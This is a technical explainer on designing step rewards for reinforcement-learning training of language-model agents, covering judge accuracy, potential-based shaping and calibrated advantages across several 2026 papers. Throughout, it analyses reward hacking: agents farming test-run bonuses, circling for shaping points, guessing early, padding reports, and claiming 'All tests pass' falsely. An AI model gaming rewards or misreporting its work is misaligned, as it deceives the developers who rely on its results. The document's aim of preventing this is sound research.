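| 5% | 27% | 92% | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 65% | 39% | 31% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 82% | 18% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% is not unusually high. SeekJudge's rate works out at roughly 4%, given that about 500 of the steps in Wan and colleagues' test set were incorrect. False alarms probably cluster, because a judge that misreads one feature of a task will misread it again. Fewer clean runs then get a flag, but those that do get several. Even so, at a 5% rate, a rule that withholds the reward from any flagged run would reject most clean 50-step runs. To avoid this, the judge would have to flag steps much less readily.

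### Accuracy before and during training

These calculations assume fixed error rates, but a judge's accuracy depends on the runs it is given, and training changes those runs. Yu demonstrated this with a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad and finish on the left half. The simulator's usual reward ignores left and right, so the agent could learn the second requirement only from a judge, the cheaper of the two Gemini models. Every 20 steps, the judge ranked descriptions of how each unfinished run continued from that point. Training then made actions followed by better-ranked continuations more likely.

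Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of pairs where one craft had landed on the left and the other on the right. Yu then trained five agents from different random starting points, and all five crashed in every episode. An untrained agent rarely lands, so almost all the early comparisons were between two crashes, which the earlier test had not covered. The descriptions also left out speed and whether the legs had touched the ground, so the judge could not tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

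Yu added those details and tried again. Accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes but stayed at 53%, about chance, on nearly equal ones. During training, the judge agreed with the true labels 60% to 69% of the time. This time all five agents learned the requirement, and at least 97% of their episodes that didn't end in a crash finished on the left. But only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% for agents trained on perfect comparisons.

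Yu attributes the remaining gap to errors on nearly equal crashes, but these can't explain all of it, because another of Yu's experiments found such errors almost harmless. On the ordinary landing task, agents trained on correct labels scored 262 on average. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the average was 258 if the errors fell on near-ties and 70 if they fell on all pairs alike. Errors on clear differences do more harm because they weaken the training signal, whereas errors on near-ties mostly cancel out. The judge was wrong on 22% of the clearly different crashes, which probably partly explains why so few craft landed.

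The judge's errors may not explain all of the disagreement. Another 43% of the episodes ended at the time limit. In Yu's earlier test of the same judge, most craft that ran out of time were standing still on both legs, and the simulator did not give the landing bonus only because an engine was still firing slightly. The judge's instructions required a craft at rest on the pad but did not mention that the engines had to be off.

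## When rewards for steps change which behaviour pays best

Even a label that is always correct can train an agent to do the wrong thing. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the hidden tests and 0.05 each time it runs the project's own tests. A program can count test runs without error, and running the tests is good practice. But an agent that runs them 40 times and never submits gets 40 × 0.05 = 2. The ten-step date-parser run, with its faulty pattern corrected, would get only 1.05.

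A strong agent can earn more than 2 by doing the task and spending its spare steps on tests. The date-parser run has nine steps that aren't test runs, so a limit of 40 steps leaves 31 for test runs. Those earn 1.55, and a passing patch adds 1. At a pass rate of 25%, the average total is 1.80, less than the 2 the agent would earn by only running tests. Attempting the task earns more only if the agent passes more than 45% of the time. A bonus of 0.01 per test run lowers that threshold to 9%, though extra test runs still increase the reward. The bonus therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, where developers most need denser rewards.

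Researchers call such additions reward shaping, and the problem is decades old. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their 1998 account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not punish riding away, and the agent rode in circles around the starting point.

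OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored 20% more on average than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the target points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling.

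### A reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their solution uses a potential, a function Φ that gives every state a number. A state here has to contain everything that affects what can happen next. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

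$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whatever potential the developer picks, the policies that were best without the extra reward are still best with it, and no others become best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, unless the developer knows something more about the environment.

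The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over a run of *T* steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. All runs of a task begin in the same state, so the agent can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$. It can influence $\Phi(s_T)$ by choosing how to end the run. The potential must therefore be zero at every ending, or the agent has a reason to stop in a state with a high potential whether or not it has solved the task.

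Setting Φ to 0.05 when the agent has tested its latest edit, and to 0 otherwise, repairs the test bonus. The agent gains 0.05 the first time it runs the tests after an edit. It gains nothing for testing the same code again, and it loses 0.05 at the next edit because the code is again untested. In the date-parser run, the agent would gain 0.05 at step 4 and lose it at step 6. It would gain and lose nothing for the edit at step 9 and the submission at step 10, since the code was already untested.

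| Run | Total with 0.05 per test run | Total with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Edits, tests once, submits and passes | 1.05 | 1 |
| Edits, submits without testing and passes | 1 | 1 |
| Runs the tests 40 times and never submits | 2 | 0 |
| Alternates edits and tests for 40 steps and never submits | 1 | 0 |

The zero at the end has to apply to runs that hit the step limit as well as to submitted runs. Otherwise an agent that ends its last cycle with a test run keeps 0.05 for doing nothing useful.

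### What the guarantee costs

Because of the same cancellation, a potential has no effect if the trainer adds up all the rewards in a run and compares only the totals, as GRPO does with one reward per run. Four failed runs still get equal scores, so the group still provides no training signal. The potential can help only if training keeps the step rewards separate, so that the 0.05 is credited to the step that ran the tests.

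Even then, the true advantage of each action stays the same. As Klassen's slides show, the shaping lowers both the action's average result, $Q(s,a)$, and the state's, $V(s)$, by $\Phi(s)$, so the difference between them is unchanged:

$$A'(s,a) = [Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)] - [V(s) - \Phi(s)] = A(s,a)$$

The blind edit at step 3 still has an advantage of −0.05, but a good potential can reduce the number of runs the trainer needs to detect it. The ideal choice is Φ = *V*, the agent's chance of success from each state. The blind edit would then earn −0.05 on average as soon as the agent made it, and the trainer would not have to separate that signal from the random variation in all the later steps.

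Nobody knows *V* in advance, so developers approximate it. In one experiment that Klassen presents, an agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose by a fixed amount with each flag. Under the theorem, a bad approximation doesn't change which policy is best, but a training run of finite length may never reach that policy. If the potential rises whenever the agent opens another file, the agent may spend most of training reading files, although reading brings no lasting reward.

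Group normalisation, which divides by the spread of scores within a group, also stops the theorem from holding exactly. If the trainer normalises each step's gains separately, a gain of 0.05 where the spread is 0.02 becomes +2.5, while a later loss of 0.05 where the spread is 0.05 becomes −1, so the two no longer cancel.

### Why most behavioural labels do not fit

Unlike a behavioural label, which marks an action, a potential scores a state. The difference matters most at the last step. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the extra reward for the last step is 0 − Φ(*s*), which depends only on the state before the agent acted. An honest closing message and a false one therefore get the same extra reward. A potential can penalise a false claim in the middle of a run, but later extra rewards cancel the penalty by the end of the run.

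Many labels also depend on other steps in the run. "Edit without reading the file" depends on earlier steps, so a developer can handle it by recording in the state which files the agent has read. "Useful test run" is harder because it depends on later steps, so it can't be computed from the state when the tests are run.

If a judge scores the situation after each step, and the trainer uses only the differences between successive scores as rewards, the judge's mistakes cancel along with the rest of the scores. A judge that overrates one situation by 0.3 adds 0.3 to the reward for entering it and takes 0.3 off the reward for leaving it. This works only if the trainer stores each score and uses it in both rewards, since a second call to the judge may return a different number. Mistakes in scores for individual actions, such as SeekJudge's nine classes, don't cancel this way. If the judge overrates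 some kind of action, the agent can get the extra reward every time it repeats that action.

### Paying once for each condition

Several designs from 2026 keep the telescoping sum but no longer require the final potential to be zero, so a failed run can keep credit for its progress. These designs lose the guarantee that step rewards don't change which behaviour is best, but they get a training signal from groups in which every run fails.

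In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 15 checks for each of three environments before training began. Five detect newly found information, five detect useful operations such as picking up the right object, and five detect invalid actions. Programs then applied the checks at every step, without a judge during training. One part of the reward, which the paper calls the breakthrough reward, is given only the first time a run meets a condition. Its total can't exceed a fixed budget, however long the run is. If that budget is below 1, the breakthrough reward can't make a failed run outscore a passing one.

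The breakthrough reward has a weight of 0.8. The other 0.2 goes to a reward that is given every time a condition holds and that also includes the penalties for invalid actions. Suppose a category of five conditions has a budget of *r*. Meeting a condition for the first time earns *r*/5, and each repeat earns *r*/25, so five repeats earn as much as one new condition. Part of the circling problem therefore remains, although a check for repeated actions that achieve nothing may catch some cases. When Zhang and colleagues gave the breakthrough reward all the weight, success in ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. The change also removed the penalties, so the drop doesn't show that rewarding repeats helps.

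In the early training that Zhang and colleagues examined, 96.5% of runs failed and 85.6% of groups contained no successful run, so a reward for partial progress had much room to help. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with TRCA reached 92.0% in ALFWorld and 78.4% in WebShop, compared with 77.9% and 71.4% with ordinary GRPO. TRCA also compares actions taken in similar situations, which may account for part of the gain. GraphGPO, a rival method that derives step credit from the paths of successful runs, reached 91.7% and 75.5%. The ALFWorld difference between TRCA and GraphGPO is well within the variation across three training runs. Zhang and colleagues explicitly don't claim policy invariance, which would mean that the added reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

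Rewarding a condition only the first time it is met has a further weakness when the agent can undo its own progress. In the date-parser run, a condition such as "31/12/2026 parses correctly" would earn the reward at step 7 and still count as met after step 9 broke the parser again. The test-run potential, by contrast, falls when the agent makes a new edit.

### Full credit for reaching the goal

Partial credit can also reward a failed run more than a successful one that takes a different route from the reference solution. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) breaks one reference solution per task into points, such as the intermediate results of a proof. The agent earns 1 for each point it reaches. Suppose the reference has ten points, the last of which is the answer. A failed run that reaches the first nine earns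 9, while a run that finds the answer by a shortcut and reaches only three of the points earns 3. Fu and colleagues call this kind of partial credit biased.

Their correction is to count a point as reached once the agent has reached the points that depend on it. Every point leads to the answer, so a correct answer earns all ten, whatever route the agent took. The step rewards add up to the number of points reached by the end, which is ten only if the agent has solved the task. So if some policy always solves the task, the same policies are best under this reward and under pass/fail.

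Suppose a pass earns ten points. A strategy that passes half the time and otherwise earns nothing averages five points, while one that never passes but always earns eight points averages eight, so the partial reward favours the strategy that never passes. Ng and colleagues' construction would avoid this by taking the eight points back at the end of a failed run, but all failed runs would then have the same total. Fu and colleagues deliberately let failed runs keep their points, and they expect that an agent with too little room to finish a task will maximise partial progress.

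They also calculated how much the denser reward helps, assuming that the agent reaches each point with probability *p* once it has reached the earlier ones. With *n* points, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update is proportional to $p^{n/2}$ for a pass/fail reward. Under some further assumptions, it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for partial credit, where each run gets one score for the points reached. The number of runs needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of this ratio. At *p* = 0.9, adding ten points multiplies the number of runs by $0.9^{-10}$, or about 2.9, under pass/fail. Under partial credit, doubling the number of points only doubles the number of runs. Scoring each segment separately is better still, with a ratio that falls no faster than 1/log *n*.

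An experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic mathematics problems broadly fits the prediction. The length in the table is the number of relationships on the shortest path from the given facts to the answer.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
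| Points reached, one score per run | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The pass/fail reward worked about as well as segment scoring on short problems, but on long ones it barely improved the model. Rewarding logical correctness did worse than pass/fail at all three problem lengths, which supports the earlier distinction between a correct step and a useful one. On real competition problems, a model trained on points solved more of one recent contest than a model trained on pass/fail (37.9% against 35.4%) but less of another (53.5% against 56.0%).

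When trained on a set of very hard problems, a model that could write up to 8,000 tokens per attempt learned to guess the answer and stop early, which Fu and colleagues had not expected. A model limited to 4,000 tokens never solved a problem during training, so all its reward came from intermediate points. When both models later had 16,000 tokens, the one trained with the shorter limit did better. Fu and colleagues suspect that the 8,000-token limit encouraged hasty guessing because it gave the model a chance of finishing.

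### When clipping breaks the sum

A large gain at one step can dominate a training update, so developers often clip rewards, cutting any value beyond a limit back to that limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, tested what clipping does to a telescoping reward. Their agents answer questions with up to three searches. The potential measures how likely the correct answer becomes, given only the question *x* and the set of documents *D* found so far:

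$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log \pi(y^*_\ell \mid x, D, y^*_{<\ell})$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, *L* is its length in tokens, and π is a frozen copy of the agent. The calculation excludes the agent's own reasoning, so the agent can't raise the potential by hinting at an answer in its notes.

If three searches move the potential from −8 to −4, then to −7, and then leave it there, the gains are +4, −3 and 0. They total +1, and the method gives the first search a credit of 1/6 after scaling. If the trainer first clips each gain to between −2 and 2, the sum is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and the first search gets no credit even though it found the useful document. Clipping can also create credit when there is no net gain. Two gains of 2 followed by a loss of 4 leave the potential where it started, but the clipped sum is +2.

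In practice, the difference between clipped gains and the telescoping total was small. On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.8% with GRPO, 41.7% with clipped gains and 42.6% with the telescoping total. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.2%, 38.1% and 38.2%. Most of the improvement over GRPO seems to come from scoring the evidence at all.

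Wang and colleagues don't describe their signal as strict potential-based shaping. They keep the final potential, normalise the credit against other runs, then clip it, and they withhold positive credit from searches that return no new documents. They say this last rule reduces repetition. At 3 billion parameters, 42.4% of runs repeated a query with GRPO, against 24.8% with the telescoping total. But at 7 billion, the share was 0.7% with GRPO and 8.4% with the telescoping total, so the rule doesn't reliably prevent repetition.

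Delayed effects are another reason to give up an exact sum. In *TRACE* (2026), the basic credit for a step is the change in an estimated value, so redundant steps can't increase the total. But a web search may only produce a list of links, and the estimated value jumps only when the agent later opens the right one. *TRACE* therefore credits the search with part of that gain, so the total no longer depends only on where the run started and ended.

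### Labels as aids and labels as goals

So far, the step rewards have served to help the agent learn to pass the hidden tests. But developers also want some behaviours, such as honest reporting, for their own sake. In the date-parser run, "All tests pass" would be a bad message even if the code were right, because the user would trust a check that the agent never made. Pass/fail training rewards honest and false messages equally, and adding step rewards based on a potential gives neither an overall advantage. To favour honest messages, the developer needs a reward that changes which policy is best.

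The penalty needed to change a behaviour depends on how much the change lowers the agent's chance of passing the task. Writing "I have not rerun the tests since my last edit" doesn't lower that chance, so in principle even a tiny penalty for false claims is enough to favour the true statement. Other goals compete with the task. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and asking permission before deleting files lowers the pass rate from 60% to 50%, asking earns more on average only if the penalty for deleting without permission exceeds 0.10. The developer then has to decide how many failed tasks to accept to prevent one unauthorised deletion.

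Rewarding a goal, such as honesty, can also encourage padding. An agent that earns 0.05 for every honest statement may fill its report with trivial truths, just as one that earns 0.05 for every test run may run needless tests. Scoring the whole report once avoids this. An agent penalised only for false claims can avoid the penalty by reporting nothing, so the label should also cover missing information.

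The same label can serve either purpose. A developer may reward test runs because they help the agent find bugs, or because company policy requires a test record for every change. In the first case, a higher pass rate on new tasks is the evidence that the reward works, and a potential is a suitable form for it. In the second, the developer should measure how often the agent tests its final code, and may accept a slightly lower pass rate in return. The judge's mistakes are also more serious when the label is a goal, because hidden tests can expose a label that doesn't help the agent pass, but can't show whether the judge is accepting false reports as honest.

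## Turning labels into training updates

Training can discourage a step even when its label has a positive reward, such as 0.3. The trainer compares this reward with the rewards of other steps, and usually adds an advantage calculated from the outcome of the whole run. Either operation can make the update for the step negative.

### How a positive reward becomes a penalty

Suppose an airline's customer-service agent attempts the same rebooking four times. At the third turn, or step, three runs look up the reservation and earn 0.3 each, while the fourth sends the customer a message and earns 0. The mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.13, so each lookup gets a normalised reward of (0.3 − 0.225) / 0.13, or about +0.58. If the developer cut the lookup reward from 0.3 to 0.03, the normalised reward would still be +0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.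 If the fourth run had instead made the correct booking and earned 1, each lookup would still earn 0.3, but its normalised reward would be −0.58.

If two of the four runs pass, each passing run has an outcome advantage of +1 and each failing run has −1. In a failing run, adding the outcome advantage to the lookup's +0.58 gives −0.42, so training makes the lookup less likely.

The usual formula for this is per-turn GRPO, which Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, introduced. In the version that Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, applied to customer service, turn *k* of rollout *i* has the advantage

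$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^I_{i,l} + A^O_i, \qquad A^I_{i,l} = \frac{r_{i,l} - \text{mean}(r_l)}{\text{std}(r_l)}$$

Here $r_{i,l}$ is the reward for turn *l*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over turn *l* of all rollouts of the task. $A^O_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage computed from the outcome, and *K* is the number of turns. The sum includes later turns, so a lookup also gets credit for a correct booking that follows it and is penalised for a later mistake.

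### The airline experiment

Modecrua and colleagues trained two models on the airline tasks of Tau-Bench, where a language model plays the customer. A run passes if the final database matches the correct one. Each task also lists the reference actions in a correct solution, so a program can compare every tool call with them.

The researchers chose their first rewards by intuition. A call that matched a reference action received 1, and one with partly correct details received between 0.5 and 0.99. A lookup received 0.3, because reading the database is harmless and usually necessary. Messages received 0, and a repeated call received -0.2. The table shows the average advantages these rewards produced and the rewards the researchers later settled on.

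| Kind of step | First reward | Advantage from step reward | After adding the outcome | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference action | 1 | +1.22 | +1.22 | 1 |
| Partly matches one | 0.5 to 0.99 | +0.11 | −0.11 | 0.5 or more |
| Lookup | 0.3 | +0.05 | −0.65 | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 0.1 | +0.03 | −1.45 | −0.1 |
| Error | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.1 |

Lookups were so common that the 0.3 hardly distinguished one run from another, which left an advantage of just +0.05, and the outcome outweighed it. Modecrua and colleagues use the term advantage misalignment for cases like this, where the combined advantage discourages a step the developer meant to encourage. Partial matches had the same problem. Other database changes also went from positive to negative, but the researchers consider that correct, since 98.5% of these changes occurred in failed runs.

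Modecrua and colleagues attribute the lookup's −0.65 advantage to failed runs, where the outcome advantage was about −0.87. In a passing run, the outcome raises the lookup's advantage. If lookups are equally common in passing and failed runs, the two effects largely cancel over many runs, as they do under ordinary GRPO. The training signal for lookups is then noisy but does not consistently discourage them.

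In the same study, 86.4% of the learning signal under sparse rewards went to turns that fully or partially matched a reference action, where some rollouts did the right thing and others didn't. With dense rewards, that share fell to 47.5%, and another 26.5% went to lookups and other database changes. Under sparse rewards, 27.5% of turns had the same reward in every rollout and so had no effect on training. These were mostly routine lookups and messages, so ignoring them did little harm.

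These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its sparse reward for the smaller model as "outcome only". An outcome reward alone gives every turn of a run the same advantage, so it can't single out decisive turns. Either the sparse version also rewarded reference actions, or the percentages measure something other than the final advantage.

### Discounting the outcome

To stop the outcome from overwhelming the step rewards, Modecrua and colleagues combined per-turn GRPO with discounted returns. They took these from Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, who had trained a model on mathematics problems with at most three turns. For the hybrid, the researchers first work backwards from the end of a run and give each turn a discounted total *S*:

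$$S_{i,K} = o_i, \qquad S_{i,k} = r_{i,k} + \gamma S_{i,k+1}$$

Here $o_i$ is the outcome reward. The discount γ is 0.9, so an outcome ten turns away counts for $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, in a turn's total. The hybrid advantage is then

$$A^{\text{hybrid}}_{i,k} = \text{GN}(S_{i,k}) + \lambda A^O_i$$

where GN is GRPO's normalisation across rollouts of the same task. The weight λ is 0.3, which keeps a reduced version of the outcome advantage for every turn.

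Per-turn GRPO normalises each turn's reward and then adds the results, which can inflate a tiny difference in reward at one turn. The hybrid adds the raw rewards before normalising, so a 1 for a correct booking still counts for more than a 0.3 for a lookup.

When the researchers recomputed the advantages of 5,952 recorded rollouts, the hybrid gave both lookups and partial matches the intended sign. The share of turns without any signal fell from 11.0% to 1.4%. But the correlation between a turn's advantage and the run's outcome also fell, from 0.836 to 0.489. Discounting gives the agent clearer credit for what it did at each turn, but less information about whether the run worked.

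### Iterative Reward Calibration

The hybrid leaves the rewards themselves unchanged. Modecrua and colleagues adjusted those with a procedure they call Iterative Reward Calibration:

1. Run the current agent on many tasks, sort its steps into kinds, and record which runs passed.
2. For each kind of step, measure how strongly its presence in a run is associated with success.
3. Set its reward in proportion to that association, or to 0 if the association is negligible.
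4. Compute the advantages and check that each kind of step gets the intended sign. If one doesn't, or if the rewards barely track success overall, repeat from the start.

The measure in the second step is a correlation. For a kind of step *c* that is either present in a run or absent, it equals

$$\rho_c = \big[P(c \mid \text{pass}) - P(c \mid \text{fail})\big]\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{f(1-f)}}$$

where *q* is the share of runs that pass and *f* the share that contain *c*. The reward is $\alpha\rho_c$, with a constant α that sets the scale. Two or three rounds were enough in practice.

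Lookups ended with a reward of 0 because their frequency was almost the same in passing rollouts (50.1%) and failing ones (50.0%). An agent looks up reservations whether it is about to cancel the right booking or the wrong one. Steps that exactly matched a reference action kept their reward of 1 because their frequency was 68.4% in passing rollouts and 1.3% in failing ones.

The published rewards follow the rule only loosely. Errors had a gap of −76 percentage points and other database changes had a gap of −1.6, yet both have a reward of −0.1. The procedure seems to have determined the signs of the rewards but left many of their sizes to judgement.

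A correlation with success also doesn't show whether a step helps. For example, an agent can't change a reservation it hasn't found, so the lookup may be indispensable, but nearly every run includes one, so lookups can't explain why some runs fail. A reward of 0 is reasonable because the agent already makes lookups. If it stopped, more runs would fail, the correlation would rise, and the next calibration would restore the reward.

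A useless step can correlate with success too. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% pass rate, and half are hard, with a 30% pass rate. The agent writes a summary in 80% of its runs on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, and the summary has no effect on the outcome. Runs with a summary then pass 78% of the time, and runs without one pass 42% of the time. A calibration that pools all tasks would therefore reward summaries. Measuring the association within each task would avoid this mistake, but not every mistake of this kind. In the fault-finding agents described earlier, repeated steps were more common in successful runs than in failed ones, but no developer would want to reward repetition on that evidence.

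Calibration also doesn't help with labels that are goals in their own right. If honest closing messages don't correlate with success, it removes the reward for them.

### What the rewards explain

Modecrua and colleagues claim that dense rewards designed by intuition lowered performance by 14 percentage points. They tested each model four times on each of 50 airline tasks from a separate version of the benchmark.

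| Training | 30-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO, sparse rewards | 54.0% | not reported |
| Per-turn GRPO, sparse rewards | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| Per-turn GRPO, first dense rewards | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Hybrid, dense rewards | 56.5% | not reported |
| Calibrated rewards | 69.5% | 66.7% |

The two runs behind the 14-point gap on the larger model (68.0% versus 54.0%) differed in learning rate as well as rewards. The sparse run's learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was three times as high. The researchers attribute about 70% of the gap (roughly ten points) to this difference, another 25% (roughly three and a half points) to the loss of focus on decisive turns, and only 5% (less than one point) to advantage misalignment. These shares are estimates, because the paper reports no pair of runs that differ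 only in learning rate.

Another comparison in the table suggests that the other settings matter a lot. Two of the runs on the larger model used sparse rewards, and they also ended 14 points apart. One used ordinary GRPO for 480 training steps, and the other used per-turn GRPO for 60. If the sparse reward was the outcome alone, the two formulas give identical advantages, so something else caused the gap. Training length is a plausible cause, since the smaller model's sparse run got worse after step 70.

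The test is also small. With 200 attempts and a pass rate near 65%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx 3.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

and more if the four attempts at one task tend to pass or fail together. The difference between two independently tested models has a standard error of almost 5 points. The smaller model's gain of 2.9 points is therefore within the noise. It is also the top of a range, since the run that produced the 66.7% scored between 59.1% and 66.7%. The larger model's gain of 11.5 points over no training is harder to dismiss, but its calibrated rewards beat sparse rewards by only 1.5 points.

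The experiment suggests that intuitive step rewards can leave an agent no better than it was before training, and that checking the sign of the advantage takes little effort. The hybrid formula alone did not fix the dense rewards, since the model trained with it scored below the untrained one. The experiment does not settle whether calibrated step rewards beat an outcome reward.

### One question per step

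A different design keeps the step rewards away from the outcome until both are on the same scale. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use JEV, the decision model from the earlier test of judges, to score each step. For every step, they ask one yes/no question, in essence "did this step make progress toward completing the task?". JEV returns a probability $p_{i,k}$. They call the method DM-PRM, short for decision-model process reward model, and compute the credit for a step as

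$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in all rollouts of the task. The final advantage is the run's usual advantage plus $w \cdot c_{i,k}$, with a weight *w* of 1 in ALFWorld. The floor of 0.1 prevents the problem from the lookup example, where normalisation made a reward of 0.03 as powerful as one of 0.3.

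At the start of training in ALFWorld, the average score was 0.15. Taking an object scored 0.37 and looking around scored 0.09. If the standard deviation were 0.2, taking an object would get a credit of +1.1 and looking around −0.3. In a failed run with an outcome advantage of −0.58, adding the credit still gives taking an object a total of about +0.5. When every run in a group fails, the outcome contributes nothing, but useful steps still get more credit. Every run failed in nine of the first 16 groups in ALFWorld and 14 of the first 16 in WebShop.

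Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 150 rounds with each method.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

In ALFWorld, the gain over GRPO was large and appeared in all three training runs. Scoring cost less than $20 per run. In WebShop, 91% of the test goals also appeared in training. When the researchers kept the test goals out of training, the gain shrank from 13.1 points to 7.8 (from 69.2% to 77.0% success, with one run of each method).

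Comparing results across papers is unreliable. With the same small model and plain GRPO, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reported 72.8% in ALFWorld, while *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 81.8%. Plain GRPO in *SALT* also reached 72.2% in WebShop, the same score Fan and colleagues reached with step credit. Their own comparison is informative mainly because they trained the ALFWorld baseline themselves, on the same games.

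JEV also has access to each run's outcome, so its scores could just repeat it. When Fan and colleagues checked this in ALFWorld, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in the scores and the outcome explained 7%, so most of the information in the scores concerns the steps. They acknowledge that the credit can change which policy training converges to, and they don't present it as potential-based shaping.

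### A rule in place of the judge

To find out whether any step credit would do, Fan and colleagues replaced JEV's answers with a simple rule. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect, or repeated an earlier step with the same result. Every other step scored 1. After 60 rounds, the results in familiar rooms were:

| Step credit added to GRPO | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 37.1% |
| Rule | 11.4% |
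| JEV | 72.1% |

The untrained model succeeds 7.6% of the time, so the rule eliminated most of the improvement GRPO would have produced. Within eight updates, the rule had removed actions without effect faster than JEV did, but the agent replaced them with looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects. These actions satisfied the rule because each produces a response, but they don't complete a task such as putting a mug in a cabinet. Success rose at first and then fell. With JEV, the same actions dropped from 23% of steps to 3%, because JEV had scored them near zero from the start.

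Each row comes from only one training run, but the gap is large and the agent's behaviour explains it. The result counts against this rule more than against rules in general, because this rule rewarded the absence of three faults, and an agent can avoid all three while doing nothing useful. TRCA's programmed checks, which also reward progress, worked well in the same game.

In WebShop, JEV's scores discouraged the agent from buying, which it must do to complete any task. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so JEV correctly gave purchases low scores, averaging 0.08, while searches averaged 0.46. The average for all steps was 0.20, so every search scored above average and nearly every purchase scored below it. In a pilot run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds.

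Fan and colleagues solved this by subtracting from each action's score the average for that kind of action, so that a purchase is compared only with other purchases and a search with other searches. The credits for each kind then add up to zero, and only the outcome determines whether the agent should buy more often. They also cut the weight to 0.3, because with a weight of 1 the agent learned to buy late.

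### Which steps to compare

The WebShop failure came from the choice of baseline, which every method in this section has to make. GRPO uses the group's mean reward, which, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, estimates how good the starting situation was. That makes it a poor baseline for later steps. By the tenth step the runs are in different situations, and a step in a promising one can look good whatever the agent does.

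Per-turn GRPO compares steps with the same turn number. This comparison was fair in Wei and colleagues' original version because the agent tried several actions from the same situation. They tested it on a two-turn search task, where all rollouts share the question at the first turn. The agent gave exactly correct answers 50% of the time, compared with 33% when they merged the same step rewards into one score per rollout. But sampling *G* actions at every turn of a *K*-turn task takes $G^{K-1}$ rollouts, so a single task with four actions per turn and ten turns would need 262,144.

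Comparing steps with the same turn number across independent runs avoids this drawback, but the steps are less closely matched. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) reports that it works well. *A²TGPO* (2026) argues that runs of one task tend to be in similar situations after the same number of turns, particularly early on, and that pooling all turns would mix early steps with late ones that have much more evidence to draw on. The match gets worse as runs diverge. At turn 12, one airline agent may be looking up a second reservation while another makes the final booking, and the lookup gets the lower score although both actions are right. Late turns also have fewer runs to compare. If only two of four runs reach turn 30 and their rewards differ, one gets +1 and the other −1, however small the difference.

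Feng and colleagues instead group actions that start from exactly the same state, wherever in the run it occurs. For example, from the same results page in an online shop, one run opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it, while another turns to the next page and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per step, opening the right product is worth 0.95, since the purchase comes one step later, and opening the wrong one is worth $0.95^3$, or 0.86. Turning the page is worth 0. This ranks the actions sensibly without a judge. Adding this comparison to GRPO raised success in ALFWorld from 72.8% to 86.7%.

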